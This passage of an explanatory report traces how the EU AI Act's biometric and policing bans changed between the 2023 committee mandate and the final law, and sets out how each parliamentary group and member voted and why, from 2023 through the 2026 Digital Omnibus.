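The member states wanted the police exceptions as well, and the last round of talks in December 2023 took more than 37 hours, according to Agence Europe. Only the scraping ban remained essentially unchanged. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025.

| Use | Committees' text, May 2023 | The Act today |
|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public spaces | Ban for everyone, no exceptions | Ban for law enforcement only, with three exceptions |
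| Identification from recordings | Ban, except for serious past crimes with judicial authorisation | High-risk but legal; authorisation to search for a suspect may follow up to 48 hours after the start |
| Sorting people by biometric traits | Ban for all sensitive or protected traits | Ban only for inferring race, political opinions, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation |
| Predicting offences | Ban if based on profiling, traits, location or past crimes | Ban for crimes only, and only if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
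| Scraping faces for databases | Ban if untargeted | Same |
| Inferring emotions | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sale of banned systems outside the EU by EU providers | Covered by the Act | Not covered |

The three exceptions for live identification resemble the Commission's, but police may use it to seek suspects for only 16 listed offences instead of 32, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Parliament therefore won tighter limits, though not the blanket ban it had backed. Member states can also pass stricter laws or not allow live identification at all.

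The main limit on the predictive policing ban is the word "solely". Police may not rate a person as a likely burglar from a personality profile alone, but they may use a profile together with other evidence. The Act also expressly allows software that supports a human assessment based on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban on sorting people by their biometric data does not apply to the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric data, or to the categorisation of such data in law enforcement.

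The uses that moved from the banned list to the high-risk list are now less regulated than the negotiators intended in 2023, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Police do not yet need the authorisation that the Act requires for running face recognition on old footage, and the high-risk requirements do not yet apply to emotion recognition at borders. Data protection law still limits both uses, as it did before the Act.

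The same amendment added the first new ban since 2024, on "nudification" apps and child sexual abuse material, after a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Parliament approved the whole package on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe, *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The new ban has applied since 2 December 2026. Unlike the biometric bans, it concerns the images a system can produce.

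## How did each group vote, and what did members say?

The EPP lost the separate vote on biometric identification but still backed the text as a whole, with 26 of the 29 members who took part in the final vote voting in favour. The Left was the only group with no votes in favour, according to the European Parliament's roll call of 11 May 2023.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
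| European People's Party (EPP) | 26 | 2 | 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 14 | 0 | 3 |
| Greens/EFA | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Identity and Democracy (ID) | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| The Left | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Non-attached members | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 7 | 12 |

The ECR sits to the right of the EPP, and ID brought together far-right parties such as France's National Rally and Italy's Lega. Non-attached members belong to no group.

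The roll call shows 83 votes in favour, one fewer than the 84 in the European Parliament's press release. The Parliament's report A9-0188/2023, tabled on 22 May, matches the roll call, listing 102 members present and a result of 83 to 7 with 12 abstentions. Agence Europe reported 84 votes in favour, while the German news service Table.Media reported 83 the next day. The documents contain no explanation for the difference. The roll call is the better record because anyone can count the names in it.

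The EPP could not have stopped the text. Even if the 26 EPP members who supported it had voted against, the committees would have adopted it by 57 votes to 33. The group probably also had more influence on the talks with the Council by keeping to the April deal than it would have had by opposing the text.

ID split along national lines. Its four votes in favour came from members of the National Rally: Patricia Chagnon, Jean-Paul Garraud, Virginie Joron and Jean-Lin Lacapelle. Three members of Lega (Alessandra Basso, Annalisa Tardino and Isabella Tovaglieri) abstained, as did Nicolaus Fest from Germany and Anders Vistisen from Denmark.

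### Why did some members withhold their support?

Most of the reasons on record come from the plenary debate of 13 June, a month after the committee vote, transcribed in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Members may have had different reasons for their votes in May, but some speakers referred directly to the committees' text.

Kateřina Konečná, who spoke for The Left, was one of them. She said the two committees' text lacked ambition. She considered AI systems that decide school admissions, hiring or dismissals to be always high-risk, but the text would not have classified them that way automatically. She also objected that it allowed employers to monitor their staff with AI without consent. She and Cornelia Ernst had tabled amendments, and she would support the law only if Parliament adopted them. Ernst wanted a ban on all facial recognition,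 including searches of recordings, and said her group would not agree to rules that helped to "perfect" human rights violations at the EU's borders. Anne-Sophie Pelletier and Miguel Urbán Crespo also voted against in committee, while their colleagues Malin Björk and José Gusmão abstained.

Konečná was right about the classification, as the committees' "significant risk" filter also covered hiring tools. The centre-left took a very different view of the text on monitoring at work. The S&D Group's June statement, *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence*, listed the protection of workers among the group's successes, because employers would have to involve trade unions and seek an agreement before using AI at work. Employers could still have gone ahead without an agreement. In the final Act, they only have to inform workers and their representatives.

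Eugen Jurzyca, a Slovak member of the ECR, voted against. In a written statement for the June debate, he said that the United Kingdom regulated AI at a tenth of the EU's cost, through principles such as fairness and transparency, while the EU went into details such as making companies responsible for their employees' AI literacy. He gave no source for the figure. The comparison is uneven because the British government had then published only a white paper, with principles for existing regulators to apply and no new law. Vincenzo Sofo, also of the ECR, abstained.

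The two EPP members who voted against, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, both belong to Sweden's Moderate Party. In the June debate, Kokalari urged members to let the police use AI in real time to stop terrorist attacks and kidnappings. She wanted the law to advance digitalisation and make people safer, and she did not criticise any other part of it. This suggests that the biometric ban was a major reason for her vote, though she did not say so. Tobé did not speak in the debate.

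Andreas Schwab was the only EPP member who abstained, and his vote is harder to explain. In June he called the text an exceptionally good compromise. He was pleased that the rules would be the same in every member state, and he thought the text had avoided regulating medical devices twice. His only reservation was about the police exceptions for missing children and terrorism, which he said had supporters well beyond the EPP.

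At least one of those supporters, Andrus Ansip, was in Renew. Ansip, a former prime minister of Estonia, had abstained in committee and opposed a complete ban on live facial recognition. He wanted courts to be able to authorise it for especially serious crimes, and argued that nobody in Europe would develop a technology that nobody there could use. Dita Charanzová, a Czech member of Renew who also abstained, objected to bans more generally, saying that people can hit their fingers with a hammer but that is no reason to ban hammers. The comparison does not quite fit, because the text banned particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. Her Renew colleague Susana Solís Pérez praised that distinction in the same debate. Renew's third abstainer, Morten Løkkegaard from Denmark, did not speak.

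Vistisen, who spoke for ID, called for sensible regulation of deepfakes and better protection of minors. But he feared that strict rules for technology companies would lead them to censor their users, as he believed earlier EU laws had. Two other ID members, neither of whom had voted in committee, supported regulation with reservations. Philippe Olivier of the National Rally said that rules alone would not make up for Europe's technological lag, and Alessandro Panza of Lega warned against burdening small companies with paperwork.

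The 19 members who did not support the text therefore had no common alternative. A stricter rule on hiring software might have won over Konečná, but it would have given Jurzyca another reason to vote against the text. Full police exceptions would have pleased Kokalari and Ansip but made the text even less acceptable to Ernst. These divisions helped the rapporteurs, because opponents who wanted opposite changes posed little threat to a compromise in the middle.

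### Who took credit for what?

Benifei and Tudorache both presented the text as a balance between fundamental rights and innovation. Benifei said the law would have to "resist the challenge of time", and Tudorache called it "very likely the most important piece of legislation in this mandate".

Axel Voss, who had negotiated for the EPP in LIBE but whose name does not appear in the roll call, was less satisfied. In the EPP Group's statement on the day of the vote, he called the Act "the right step" but complained that some people had a "fear-driven approach" to AI and that European industry was still not getting the chance to keep up with the United States and China. In the June debate he said that the Commission's 2020 white paper had promised an "ecosystem of excellence" and an "ecosystem of trust", but that only the second was left in the bill.

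Several groups claimed credit for the rules on foundation models. Deirdre Clune, the EPP's negotiator in IMCO, said her group had wanted to address these models "from the start" and was "extremely pleased" that its proposal was in the final text. Svenja Hahn, Renew's negotiator in IMCO, credited "liberal pressure" for the choice of quality standards over bans or a blanket high-risk label, according to the ALDE Party (2023), of which she was vice-president. The S&D Group said it had "successfully pushed" to extend the Act to systems like ChatGPT.

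These claims can all be true, because each describes a different contribution. Clune stressed the exchange of information between a model's developer and the companies that build on it, Hahn stressed the level of regulation, and the S&D stressed the decision to cover such systems at all. But the rapporteurs came from Renew and the S&D, and their 2022 draft had left these models out. Tudorache admitted in June that generative AI had taken him "by surprise and by storm". He also said that all the groups had overwhelmingly agreed on the new rules, which makes it less likely that any one group had to force the others to accept them.

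Renew and the ECR both took credit for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test an AI system under an authority's supervision before they sell it. Renew's Hahn called stronger sandboxes her priority. In the ECR Group's *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, Kosma Złotowski listed sandboxes and help for small companies among the ECR proposals included in the compromise. The Commission's 2021 bill already provided for sandboxes, and the committees' main change was to require every member state to set one up. Hahn's claim to have strengthened sandboxes is more accurate than Złotowski's claim that they were an ECR proposal. His ECR colleague Adam Bielan was also more accurate when he later welcomed sandboxes "within every Member State".

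In June, Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023) credited the group with the safeguards on fundamental rights and the environment. The centre-left S&D made similar claims. The S&D has the better case on the rights assessment, which Benifei had requested, and the Greens on environmental risk, which they had requested.

Hahn also said that the text "defies conservative surveillance wishes and left-wing fantasies of over-regulation". But three members of her group abstained, and Rob Rooken, a conservative and the ECR's negotiator in LIBE, was one of the firmest opponents of biometric surveillance. After the committee vote, Rooken said that Parliament had "made an effort to protect the fundamental rights of EU citizens". In June he said that he usually votes against EU legislation but supported this bill. He also said that he opposed searches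 of recordings as well as live identification, because exceptions tend to grow.

Złotowski argued for the law mainly on economic grounds. He said that people who want a shorter working week need higher productivity, which AI can provide. He hoped the law would counter the "extreme views" of recent months and reduce distrust of the technology.

Marcel Kolaja, a Czech member of the Greens, told Agence Europe that the main results were the bans on live facial recognition and social scoring and the rules for software that monitors students during online exams. The final Act kept the rules on exam software, which it lists as high-risk. Kolaja also said that AI systems "will not be able to discriminate". That went too far, because a law can forbid and punish discrimination but cannot make it impossible.

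### Did the majority hold?

Parliament and its committees voted on the Act three more times before it became law. The plenary vote of June 2023 left the committees' text unchanged. The two committees approved the agreement with the Council on 13 February 2024, Agence Europe reported, and the full Parliament approved it a month later.

Two years on, both committees and the full Parliament each voted twice on the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* describes the committees' position, and its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* describes the plenary vote that followed. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) reports the committees' second vote, on the agreement with the Council.

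| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees, AI Act mandate, 11 May 2023 | 83 | 7 | 12 | 81% |
| Plenary, AI Act mandate, 14 June 2023 | 499 | 28 | 93 | 80% |
| Committees, final AI Act, 13 February 2024 | 71 | 8 | 7 | 83% |
| Plenary, final AI Act, 13 March 2024 | 523 | 46 | 49 | 85% |
| Committees, Omnibus mandate, 18 March 2026 | 101 | 9 | 8 | 86% |
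| Plenary, Omnibus mandate, March 2026 | 569 | 45 | 23 | 89% |
| Committees, final Omnibus, 2 June 2026 | 93 | 4 | 15 | 83% |
| Plenary, final Omnibus, 16 June 2026 | 423 | 57 | 174 | 65% |

The alliance between the groups held up better than their agreement on particular rules. The vote shares are steady until the last vote, but the texts members voted on differ. The law of March 2024 allowed police uses that the 2023 mandate had banned, and the Omnibus postponed duties that the same groups had voted for.

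The EPP, the S&D, Renew and the Greens formed the core of the majority. In the committees in May 2023, 74 of their 80 voting members supported the text. In March 2024, 420 of 441 supported the final Act, according to HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles Parliament's roll calls. The Greens voted 58 to 6 in favour, although the negotiators had given up the blanket ban on live identification. The Left still opposed the Act, by 21 votes to 4 with 4 abstentions. ID had moved closer to the majority, with 41 in favour, 1 against and 11 abstaining.

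Abir Al-Sahlani, a Swedish member of Renew, supported the mandate in committee in 2023 but voted against the final Act in 2024, then voted for the Omnibus in 2026.

The four core groups also backed the Omnibus in June 2026. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* shows 373 of their 411 voting members in favour. Outside these groups, only 50 of 243 members supported it, compared with 103 of 177 for the Act in 2024. In the ECR, 62 of the 75 members who voted abstained, as did 51 of 77 in Patriots for Europe, the group that most of ID's parties, including the National Rally and Lega, had joined after the 2024 election.

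The ECR had given some warning of this. In March it supported the committees' position, but the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns* said the compromise fell short of what Europe needed to stay competitive. The drop was sharpest among French members: 65 had voted for the Act in 2024, but only 7 voted for the Omnibus in June 2026, while 57 abstained.

By then Kokalari, one of the seven who had voted against the committees' text in 2023, was leading Parliament's work on the amendment with Michael McNamara of Renew. She was co-rapporteur for IMCO and he was co-rapporteur for LIBE. The final Act had already given the police most of the exceptions she had asked for in 2023, and she was now concerned about the cost to companies. In March 2026 she said that the law should not "punish companies who introduce innovative AI features in safe products". According to the European Parliament, she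 told entrepreneurs before the final vote in June that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". McNamara said the same law extended some deadlines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture".

The Omnibus included much of what Voss had called for in June 2023, when he wanted technical standards to be ready on time, fewer overlaps with other laws and relief for small companies. It gave the standards bodies more time and extended some of the relief for small companies to somewhat larger firms. Schwab had believed in 2023 that the AI Act text spared medical devices from double regulation, but in March 2026 the committees were still asking for lighter duties on them, as well as on toys and radio equipment. The final law removed the overlap only for machinery.
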